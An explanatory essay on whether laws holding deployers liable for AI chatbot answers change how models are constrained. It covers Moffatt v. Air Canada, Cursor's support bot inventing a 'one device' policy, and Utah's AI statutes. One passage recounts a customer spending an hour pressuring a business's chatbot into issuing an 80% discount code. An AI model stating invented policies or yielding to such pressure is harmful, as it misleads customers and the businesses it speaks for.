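# Does making deployers responsible for AI outputs change how models are constrained?

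## Who answers for an AI's words, and where its behaviour can be constrained

Language models generate text by imitating patterns in very large collections of writing. Businesses now use them to answer customers' questions, summarise search results and handle small transactions, but the models sometimes write things that are false. When a false answer has lost somebody money or damaged their reputation, courts and legislatures in several countries have begun to treat it as a statement by the company whose service displayed it. A legal rule that does this is an attribution rule.

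Attribution rules usually hold the deployer responsible, meaning the firm that offers a model to customers or the public. The developer, which trains the model, is often a different company. The firm liable for a bad answer may therefore have little control over the model that produced it, and it is unclear how much of the legal pressure reaches the developer. It is also unclear whether that pressure, where it has an effect, leads to a better-behaved model or to a check on the same model's output.

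### The chain from developer to customer

An airline that wants a support bot might rent access to a model from a developer, because training its own would cost far too much. The airline writes a system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) telling the model to act as its assistant, connects the model to its fare rules, and puts a chat window on its website. A passenger asks whether she can change a cheap ticket without a fee, and the bot wrongly says she can. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

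Different firms in this chain know different things about what might go wrong. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that developers know the limitations and typical failures of their models but not how other firms will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, but they adapt it in the settings where harm occurs. In the example, the developer has never read the airline's fare rules, and the airline has little idea how often the model invents a rule. The terms for these firms also vary. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model before a business puts it to use. The airline does both, and is called the deployer here.

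*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds cloud companies, data suppliers and specialist intermediaries to the chain. It also describes how a deployer can become locked in to one model, because an application that depends on that model's quirks is expensive to move to another, which weakens the deployer's threat to leave. Large corporate customers, the paper observes, can have notable influence over model providers. A provider might listen to an international airline but not to a small travel agency.

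### Three legal routes to the deployer

The simplest legal answer is that the bot is the airline's tool, and a company is responsible for its machines much as it is for a misprinted sign. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, traces this view through decisions on ordinary programmed computers, including the British Columbia judgment *Century 21 v. Rogers*, which held that a firm does not escape liability by automating an act.

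The best-known older example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to State Farm's local agent and told the agent about the accident. The agent collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time of collection. Other employees knew of the accident by 6 October, but the division that handled policies processed the payment as normal. Its computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and denied cover more than a month later.

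State Farm argued that a computer had unavoidably produced the reinstatement, so the company had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover. The court disagreed in a sentence that lawyers still quote: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It held more narrowly that State Farm waived its right to refuse by issuing the policy even though its staff had the facts. The judges attributed the mistake to the human agent rather than treating the computer as State Farm's agent, because the computer would have dated the policy correctly if he had supplied the time.

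That sort of tracing is much harder with a language model. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) contrast earlier software, which has a bounded set of possible responses that a programmer can search for the error, with systems that could produce almost anything a person could write. The airline could read its entire system prompt and find nothing that told the bot to waive a fee. This seems to weaken the court's reasoning in *Bockhorst*, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it, more than its conclusion that a company answers for its computer.

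The tool theory also doesn't settle whose tool a program is. In August 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser can act on Amazon's website for a shopper. According to *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the lawyer's blog internetcases, the court treated the shopper as the person who accessed the site and the browser as the means, so Perplexity avoided liability. The decision is narrow and concerns unauthorised access to computers, not false statements, but it attributed the act to the person who directed the software rather than the firm that made it. An airline's support bot is an easier case because it speaks to passengers for the airline.

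A second route is agency law, which governs when one party (the principal) answers for what another (the agent) says or does on its behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of US common law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done, and this includes implied authority to fill gaps in the instructions. In Desai and Riedl's example, an assistant told only to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service.

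Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. If an airline puts a uniformed clerk behind its counter, the clerk's waiver of a fee may bind the airline even if a manager had privately forbidden it. The doctrine applies fairly well to a chatbot, because it depends on the passenger's belief and the airline's conduct. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is far from clear how a court would establish that for a program.

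Strictly, though, a bot cannot be an agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that the Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons, meaning individuals or entities that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A language model can do neither, and it cannot give the consent that creates an agency relationship or owe the loyalty that the relationship demands. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which leads back to the tool theory, although the commentary qualifies this with "at present". Powell would like the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons for this purpose. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar practical result without making AI systems persons, by treating them as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable human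 principals.

The same obstacle exists in English law. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, but only because the employee is a legal person who is also liable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, though an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one.

The lack of a person on the other end also raises a practical problem, because principals ordinarily control agents through pay, supervision and the threat of sanctions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that these methods will work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The prospect of being fired keeps most clerks from inventing fare rules, but a model has no job to lose. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law is more useful as a specification of the harms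 to avoid, which engineers must then meet by technical means. On that view, legal pressure can alter a bot's behaviour only if it leads some firm to change the software.

The third route, negligence in supplying information, doesn't require a court to decide what the bot is. According to Sookman, a claimant in Canada must prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she suffered a loss as a result. A tribunal took this route in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim over a chatbot's wrong answer.

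England has no court decision on whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf. The nearest substitute is a non-binding legal statement drafted by an expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026). According to the London firm Enyo Law's summary, *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it or represents that the chatbot's statements are correct. The taskforce expects that people who use AI carelessly, and firms that build an application for one narrow purpose, will often be liable for harm they could have foreseen. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for harm from a use it could not have foreseen. The airline is therefore the first to face liability, and the taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions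 between the airline and its suppliers.

### Fault and strict liability

Attribution determines whose statement a false answer is. Whether that party is liable for the falsehood alone depends on whether the law requires fault. Under a fault standard such as negligence, the passenger must show that the airline was careless, while under strict liability she need only show that the thing went wrong and hurt her. English law mostly requires fault. According to Enyo Law, the main exception is a statute on defective products that covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and applies to AI only inside a physical product such as a robot. It does not cover a wrong answer about a ticket fee. A company can also be liable without fault if it warrants in a contract that something will be true.

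The two standards encourage different engineering. A firm that must pay for every error has reason to reduce errors as cheaply as it can, and gains nothing from precautions that do not work. If it pays only for carelessness, it has reason to take precautions that a court will recognise as reasonable, and to keep records of them. Sookman suggests that Air Canada might have defended its chatbot's wrong answer as not negligent by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot. Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility for agents and machines has never been absolute, and depends on which risks a firm could foresee and what it did about them. When a system errs in unforeseeable ways, a fault standard may leave no one liable for many of its errors.

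### Where a firm can intervene

Training is the deepest level at which a model can be constrained. Changes to training alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they apply wherever firms use that model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how they should behave. The document states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but concedes that training is difficult and that the models' behaviour might not always match what it describes. Deployers can sometimes work at this level too. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, course material for people who build on the company's cloud services, suggests fine-tuning, which means training a copy of a model further on the deployer's own data. It also suggests choosing a simpler model where the task allows.

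Most of what the airline can do doesn't involve changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the system prompt, which Microsoft also calls a metaprompt, to tell the model never to quote a fee without checking the fare rules. It can also use grounding, which means giving the model documents and requiring its answer to agree with them. Usually a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the passenger's question before the model sees it. Grounding helps only when the search finds the right passage and that passage is up to date.

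An output filter is a separate check that blocks or alters an answer before the user sees it. The filters Microsoft describes sort text into four levels of severity in five categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm and task-adherence. None of these is factual accuracy, so an airline worried about false promises would need a different check.

With human review, an employee checks the bot's answers before they reach the passenger. This can catch errors that no one predicted, but it gives up much of the saving that made the bot attractive, and Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers may in time approve what the AI proposes without scrutiny. Finally, the airline can restrict what the bot does or, at the extreme, switch it off. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends prewritten answers for some queries, limits on what users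 can ask, and a plan for rolling the system back quickly.

Microsoft's guidance also recommends telling users that answers may be inaccurate. Such a notice may affect whether a passenger's reliance on an answer was reasonable, and therefore whether she wins her case, but it doesn't change the answers.

### Telling a changed model from a surface fix

When a company announces after a lawsuit that it has fixed its AI, it rarely makes clear which of these things it did. Three tests help distinguish a change in the model from a surface fix.

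1. Did the weights change?
2. Does the change hold when another firm uses the same model?
3. Does it hold for cases nobody listed?

The second test is easiest to see where one company is both developer and deployer. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the instructions behind its Claude apps and notes that updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API", the interface through which other firms use the models. If Anthropic fixed a fault by rewriting those instructions, the change would help users of its own apps but not the airline's passengers.

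For the third test, suppose the airline has had a complaint about change fees. A tester would ask the bot about baggage fees, or ask the original question in Portuguese. A filter that looks for the phrase "free ticket change" will miss both.

| Change | Weights change? | Holds at another firm? | Holds for unlisted cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the shared model | Yes | Yes, once that firm adopts the new version | Often, though training can be narrow too |
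| Airline fine-tunes its own copy | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| New system prompt | No | No | Partly, if the instruction is general |
| Grounding in the fare rules | No | No | Yes, where the documents cover the question |
| Output filter | No | Only if the platform supplies it to everyone | Rarely for a word list, more often for a trained classifier |
| Human review | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
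| Narrowing or withdrawal | No | No | Yes, by refusing the question |

No single test is enough. Fine-tuning passes the first test but fails the second, while a filter that a cloud company applies for all its customers does the reverse. Such filters are common. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* describes the model and the safety system as platform layers, where many applications share built-in protections, while prompts, grounding and interfaces vary by application. A developer could also retrain a model on only the question that caused the lawsuit and leave its answers to similar questions unchanged.

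The tests also don't measure how much a change helps. Careful grounding may give the airline's passengers correct fares more reliably than a newer model would, but the next firm to rent the model gets no benefit from it.

### Two expectations about what liability does

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, expect liability to improve AI systems or remove them. They wrote in June 2026, after a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. They argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company that hires human writers is liable for their inaccuracies. If using an AI instead excused the company, firms would have a reason to replace people with machines to avoid liability for mistakes.

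They then apply this to Google. They estimate that it produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries and a volume of more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the figure is best read as an upper estimate. They accept that most of the errors are harmless, but would welcome a rule that forced Google to invest until harmful errors became extremely rare. Where firms cannot make a system good enough, as may be true of AI lawyers or doctors, liability would make the business unprofitable, and they write that they are "OK with this outcome."

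The other expectation is that a deployer under legal pressure will choose the cheapest filter that a judge or a journalist can see. This is a reasonable inference from costs and incentives more than an established finding. A deployer can add a filter in days without anyone's permission, whereas retraining takes far longer and, for most deployers, is controlled by another company. A fault standard makes a filter more attractive, because a visible precaution is evidence of care. There is also some indirect support in Microsoft's guidance, which tells deployers who discover an unexpected harm to block the problematic prompts and responses as quickly as possible, and then to investigate and implement a long-term solution. This is sensible in an emergency, and the cynical prediction is only that many firms will go no further than blocking once complaints end.

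*Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?*, a response to Schneier and Sanders on the security blog flyingpenguin, disputes their prediction on different grounds. It objects that they expect the same rule to fix Google's summaries and put AI doctors out of business, but give no criterion for telling in advance which will happen. They also never define fault, and "liable for inaccuracies" would be a harsher standard than human professionals face. The response adds that most errors are too small for anyone to sue over, that large companies can shift the liability in their terms of service, and that a company facing unlimited exposure may well drop the feature rather than spend years improving it.

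The last objection is weaker than the blog implies, since Schneier and Sanders say they would accept withdrawal. The missing criterion is a real gap. Neither side discusses the fact that Google, their main example, develops the model behind its search summaries as well as deploying it. Google can therefore retrain its model after a judgment against it, while the airline cannot retrain a model it shares with thousands of other customers. The airline can fine-tune a copy if the developer allows that, add its own prompts and filters, switch the bot off, or press its supplier for something better. Its bargaining power with the supplier depends on its contract and the cost of moving to another model.

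## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a small claim over a chatbot's wrong answer

In February 2024, Air Canada lost a dispute over an answer from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after his grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's incorrect account of the airline's refund rule. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims quickly and informally, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 (all sums in the case are in Canadian dollars). Lawyers who write about company chatbots still tend to begin with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and several describe it inaccurately.

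### The chat and the refund claim

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers people travelling because of a death in the family. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes a screenshot of the reply. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

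Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back. On the day of the first purchase, Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. The evidence did not show whether the employee mentioned when a passenger had to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and then exchanged emails with the airline into February 2023.

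On 5 February Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and instead offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

### How the tribunal found negligence

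Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term negligent misrepresentation, but Rivers read the claim that way and applied the five-part test for it. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was inaccurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on it, having no way to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Moffatt lost money because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

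The reasoning on the remaining element, carelessness, is thin. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. To support this, he wrote that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the answer, but they don't show that the airline did anything wrong when it built or checked the chatbot.

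Air Canada also argued that its tariff, the document containing its conditions of carriage, protected it. This defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

Rivers calculated the loss as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the cost of two $380 fares plus taxes and charges. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88, because the calculation contains two $10 errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the discounted flight to Toronto comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

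### Two common errors about the case

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also excuse the airline from whatever its human staff told customers. Rivers wrote in the tribunal's decision, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity," and called this "a remarkable submission". Many accounts attribute the tribunal's phrase to the airline. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a Canadian law firm's note on the case, gives it as the airline's defence, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline held the chatbot responsible for its own statements.

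It is hard to know how seriously Air Canada meant this argument. In an email exchange among law professors, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the airline was borrowing from defamation cases in which courts had held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, replied that an employee, possibly with no legal training, had represented the airline, and that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers. The argument is therefore weak evidence that large companies plan to deny responsibility for what their chatbots say.

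It is also an error to treat the case as one about a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but a spokesperson later said that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article for Canadian lawyers in National Magazine. McMillan suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords in a customer's question to prewritten replies, in which case the mistake could have been an outdated script. Business Law Today nevertheless refers to "Air Canada's AI chatbot", and GZERO Media went from the ruling to generative AI's tendency to make things up, suggesting that liability could drastically change how AI companies act.

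If so, somebody could have corrected the sentence about 90 days in the script. There would have been no weights to retrain, so the case could not show whether liability leads to better models. Barry Sookman goes further in an update to his commentary, writing that if the spokesperson's account is accurate, the decision affirms old law about programmed computers and offers no insight into how courts will treat AI. That seems slightly too strong, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot", and that reasoning would apply equally to a language model. Rivers's finding of carelessness is harder to apply, because a language model has no script to proofread.

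### What the ruling leaves open

The decision binds only the two parties. In an unrelated dispute, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its previous decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. Steve Hedley, who started the professors' email exchange, called *Moffatt* a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The decision has still had wide influence. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026), written at a South African law firm in October, uses it as the starting point for the question of whether a company is responsible for a misleading chatbot.

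The decision gives almost no guidance on what counts as reasonable care over a chatbot, which a firm would need to know to avoid Air Canada's result. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether following established standards would be enough to defeat a negligence claim, but the tribunal had no evidence of such compliance. Air Canada's loss does show that a firm with a wrong answer on its website and no account of its precautions can lose without the customer proving any particular lapse. The fault standard therefore worked much like strict liability for a firm that stays silent.

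McMillan advised clients to test a chatbot rigorously before launch, add disclaimers about possible errors, and keep the chatbot as simple as the job allows. It also suggested that a rule-based chatbot might be safer, and a company that chose one would avoid language models altogether. None of these recommendations involves asking a developer to change a model, although a deployer that tests several models and rents the most accurate would put some commercial pressure on developers.

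It is also uncertain whether a warning would have protected Air Canada from liability. Barry Sookman notes that the airline does not appear to have relied on any website disclaimer, and he leaves open whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system known to make mistakes. McMillan cautions that disclaimers may not fully protect a company. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that they shouldn't, because a firm that presents a chatbot as its official support channel invites customers to trust it.

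*Moffatt* tends to support Hinojosa's position. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule, which is more useful to a customer than a general warning, but the tribunal did not think Moffatt had to follow the link. A standard warning about possible errors would probably have helped the airline no more than the link did. A specific notice, such as one saying that the chatbot could not confirm refund rules, would have given the airline a stronger argument.

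### The missing developer

No developer was a party to the case, and the decision does not identify who built the chatbot. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, explained to National Magazine how a developer might have become involved if the product had been a defective AI system. The airline would name the developer as a third party to recover its losses if it lost the case. The customer would then try to add the developer to the original claim. That would succeed only if the developer owed a duty of care to someone who had never bought anything from it, and Canadian courts had not yet decided whether developers owe such a duty.

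The developer would probably blame the deployer in return. Kirsten Thompson, a technology lawyer quoted in the same article, compares this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp, where the employer blames the agency for the person it sent and the agency blames the employer's training. A deployer that wrote the chatbot's instructions and supplied its documents would have some trouble showing that the underlying model was at fault. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts, at least initially, to place the risk on the companies that use AI, particularly where consumers are harmed. She thinks it will be more complicated when one company develops a tool and others use it along a supply chain.

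An airline facing a claim for $880 also has little reason to spend money on a second dispute with its supplier. Cases like this are more likely to affect developers if deployers see many similar claims and raise them when they negotiate. Thompson similarly expects companies to push back against their technology suppliers as they come to understand what they have bought.

### What Air Canada changed

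The decision's only evidence that Air Canada fixed the chatbot is the employee's email about updating it. The airline sent that email in February 2023, a year before the ruling, so it was prompted by a customer's complaint rather than a finding of liability. The threat of a claim may have played a part, but the email does not show that.

After the ruling, Air Canada said that it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Neither that statement nor the decision establishes whether the airline corrected the answer, replaced the chatbot or took it down, so it is unknown whether the airline intervened or at which layer.

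The airline still plans to use AI. Falconer (2026), in *Air Canada targets more proactive, personalised passenger experience with AI*, reports on a September 2026 conference where Tom Stevens, the vice president for customer experience, described using AI and better data to anticipate what passengers need and to give employees more information. A system that informs staff carries less of the risk that Moffatt exposed, because an employee can catch a mistake before a customer acts on it. Stevens did not connect the airline's plans to the case in his remarks, though.

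### Cursor's invented login policy

A support bot at Anysphere, which makes the AI programming tool Cursor, provides a clearer example of a language model inventing a rule. In April 2025 Cursor logged some users out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, which said this was expected behaviour under a new policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

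The story spread quickly among programmers, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Part of the anger was about disclosure. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a machine.

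Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* reports that the company then fixed the bug, which affected people on slow connections, announced refunds for affected users and began labelling all AI-generated support replies. This is a brief summary by a news aggregator, so it is a weaker source than the others.

Fixing the bug gave fewer customers reason to ask about logouts, and the label showed them that a bot was answering. Neither measure would make the bot less likely to invent a policy about something else. The label might also help the company in a later lawsuit by weakening a customer's claim to have relied on the reply. Anysphere may have made other changes that it did not publicise, such as rewriting the bot's instructions or giving it better documents, but these would have affected only Cursor's own support service.

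There is also no trace of pressure on whoever trained the model. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Anysphere alongside an unknown developer of the language model. Cursor also kept automating support work. Truell told a conference in December 2025 that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). This use is lower-risk, because an employee misled about company policy can ask a colleague.

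No court was involved, so Cursor's response can't be credited to an attribution rule. Lost subscriptions and bad publicity are enough to explain it. Cursor responded within days, while Air Canada's customer waited fifteen months for a decision. Any change Air Canada made after *Moffatt* could also have been a response to embarrassment, because the award was tiny but the case was reported around the world.

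### Disputes that end in a refund

Hinojosa describes a more recent dispute, relying only on a Reddit post from February 2026. A customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its AI chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

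Hinojosa would generally use apparent authority to hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, but she accepts that this customer's conduct made the case easier to resolve. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the answer, whereas someone who has spent an hour wearing down a chatbot has more reason to suspect that the offer is not genuine. The business's ordering system, a conventional piece of software, also protected it by accepting only valid codes, whatever the chatbot had written. That check would have worked equally well with any model.

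The British dispute produced no ruling, and commentators in 2026 were still citing *Moffatt* as their example of a company held liable for its support chatbot. Later decisions may exist, since small claims can easily go unnoticed, but firms also have good reason to settle. McMillan advises companies to strongly consider settling, because a claim worth $812.02 brought Air Canada international news coverage. A firm that quietly refunds each customer who complains can leave its chatbot unchanged as long as the refunds cost less than fixing it.

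## Utah's rule that "the AI said it" is no defence

Since 2024, a Utah statute has prevented companies from defending themselves against a state agency by blaming their AI. An agency can pursue a company over a chatbot even after a refund has ended the customer's dispute. The statute doesn't require companies to make their chatbots more accurate. Utah's other AI laws set out more specific steps for companies and reward them for taking those steps.

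### Three versions of the rule

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (S.B. 149) introduced the rule on 1 May 2024. A company accused of breaking any statute that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

Each part of the rule could apply to an airline's support bot. Utah's consumer sales law lists false claims of a price advantage and charges the customer never agreed to among its deceptive practices. The airline could not blame its bot for a statement, such as describing a discount that did not exist, or for an act, such as charging a passenger for an unwanted upgrade. The third part covers people who use AI to break the law, such as a manager who invents a "final days" sale and has the bot promote it.

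The bill's official summary misleadingly describes liability for AI that violates consumer law "if not properly disclosed", but the rule itself contains no such condition. If a company's chatbot misstates a fare, the company gets no protection from having disclosed that the chatbot is a machine.

In 2025 the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (S.B. 226) repealed the rule and re-enacted it in the same words in a new chapter, but narrowed the definition of generative AI. The definition now covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer", so it probably excludes a program that writes product descriptions for a shop. Both versions also require "non-scripted outputs". If Air Canada's chatbot matched keywords to prewritten replies, as McMillan suggested, Utah's rule would not have applied to it. This exclusion does little for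 a company with a scripted bot, because the company can't easily blame a script that its own staff wrote.

The rule is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code. The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026) updated a cross-reference in the section and added the AI chapter to the list of laws the division enforces. Since July 2026 that list has had 32 chapters, covering subjects such as telephone fraud, pawnshops, online dating and data privacy. It does not include the common law of negligence, under which Moffatt won. A passenger bringing the same claim in Utah could not rely on section 13-77-102, although the chapter leaves her other legal rights intact.

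Under a criminal provision in Utah's S.B. 149, a court can convict someone who commits an offence with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompts it to commit one. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes statutes in Utah and Idaho that prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI as a legal person. Utah would therefore have to repeal its statute to adopt Powell's proposal to give autonomous systems that status.

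### What the fines punish

The current chapter, published as the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allows the division's director to fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation. A court can impose the same fine, order the company to give up money it received, and direct that money to the people the company injured. Disobeying an administrative or court order can cost a further $5,000 per violation.

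Section 13-77-102 only removes a defence, so a company cannot violate it. The chapter's duties are to disclose the use of AI and, for licensed professionals, to follow the rules of their occupation. The $2,500 fine therefore applies to a company that conceals that its bot is an AI, while the penalty for a chatbot's false statement comes from whichever consumer statute the statement broke. The chapter also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each conversation counted separately, a thousand conversations could bring $2.5 million in fines.

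The division can enforce its statutes fairly simply. If it has reasonable cause to believe that a company broke one, it can issue a citation, which becomes final unless the company asks for a review within 20 days. It can reach some companies outside Utah, including through the internet connections of Utah residents. It cannot take similar action against a developer that rents models to businesses unless the developer has itself broken one of the 32 chapters.

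### What the rule adds

Companies were already responsible for their own misleading statements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises S.B. 149 as establishing that consumer protection law "still applies when a person uses AI". Half a century earlier, in *Bockhorst*, a federal appeals court had rejected an insurer's attempt to blame its computer. Utah's rule therefore mainly blocks a defence that would probably have failed anyway. It has some practical value because the division doesn't have to spend time on whether a program can be an agent, and a company can't use that uncertainty to bargain for a smaller penalty.

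The rule sets no standard for the model, such as required testing or a maximum error rate, and it treats a retrained model the same as one with a new filter. A Utah company that rents a chatbot has much the same reason to care about false answers as it did before 2024.

The rule may also have a gap. S.B. 149 reprinted the state's main list of deceptive practices, which at that time applied to what a supplier did "knowingly or intentionally". An airline that didn't know its bot was inventing discounts could argue that it had therefore committed no violation, and the rule bars only defences to a violation. The division could reply that the same section contains a general ban on deceptive practices without those words, or that the airline knew it was using a program that sometimes makes things up. The text doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

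If knowledge does matter, it affects which errors a company will fix. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake when Moffatt sent the screenshot. After that, it could hardly have pleaded ignorance of the 90-day answer, but it could have pleaded ignorance of every other answer the chatbot gave. A company in that position has a strong reason to correct the errors that customers report and much less reason to search for others, because a search might reveal errors it would rather not know about. The company will probably patch individual answers, which does nothing for cases that nobody has identified.

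### A safe harbour for labels and a defence for paperwork

S.B. 149 required anyone using generative AI in activities the division regulates to disclose its use if a customer asked, and required licensed professionals to disclose it in advance. S.B. 226 relaxed both duties. The customer's question must now be clear and unambiguous, and professionals must disclose AI use without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those involving health data or medical advice.

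S.B. 226 also created a safe harbour that protects a company from enforcement action for breaching the disclosure duties if its AI clearly identifies itself both at the start of an interaction and throughout it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) presents the two requirements as alternatives, but the statute joins them with "and", so an opening notice alone is not enough.

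A company can qualify for this safe harbour by adding a line to its system prompt, or possibly by putting a permanent label in the chat window. Neither measure changes the bot's answers, just as Cursor's labels on its AI support replies don't change those replies. The safe harbour also doesn't protect the company from a claim that one of the bot's answers was deceptive.

Utah requires considerably more of companies that offer mental-health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) limits what they may do with personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose what it is. It also offers them an affirmative defence, which the company must prove. The resulting section, *Mental health chatbots*, confines the defence to actions under the state's licensing law. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes this as a deal in which the company files a policy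 with the Division of Consumer Protection and receives protection from licensing violations in return. A user harmed by the chatbot could still sue for negligence.

The policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company regularly tests its performance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that the company must also have been complying with its filed policy when the alleged violation occurred.

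The company must also keep documentation of the chatbot's foundation models (the large general-purpose models that such products run on) and the training data. This is one of the few parts of Utah's law that puts pressure on the developer. A small therapy app that rents its model would have to ask the developer about the training data, and might choose another supplier if the answer was too vague. But the company only has to describe the model, so an app with a poor model and accurate records could comply. The developer is therefore pushed to supply information rather than to retrain the model.

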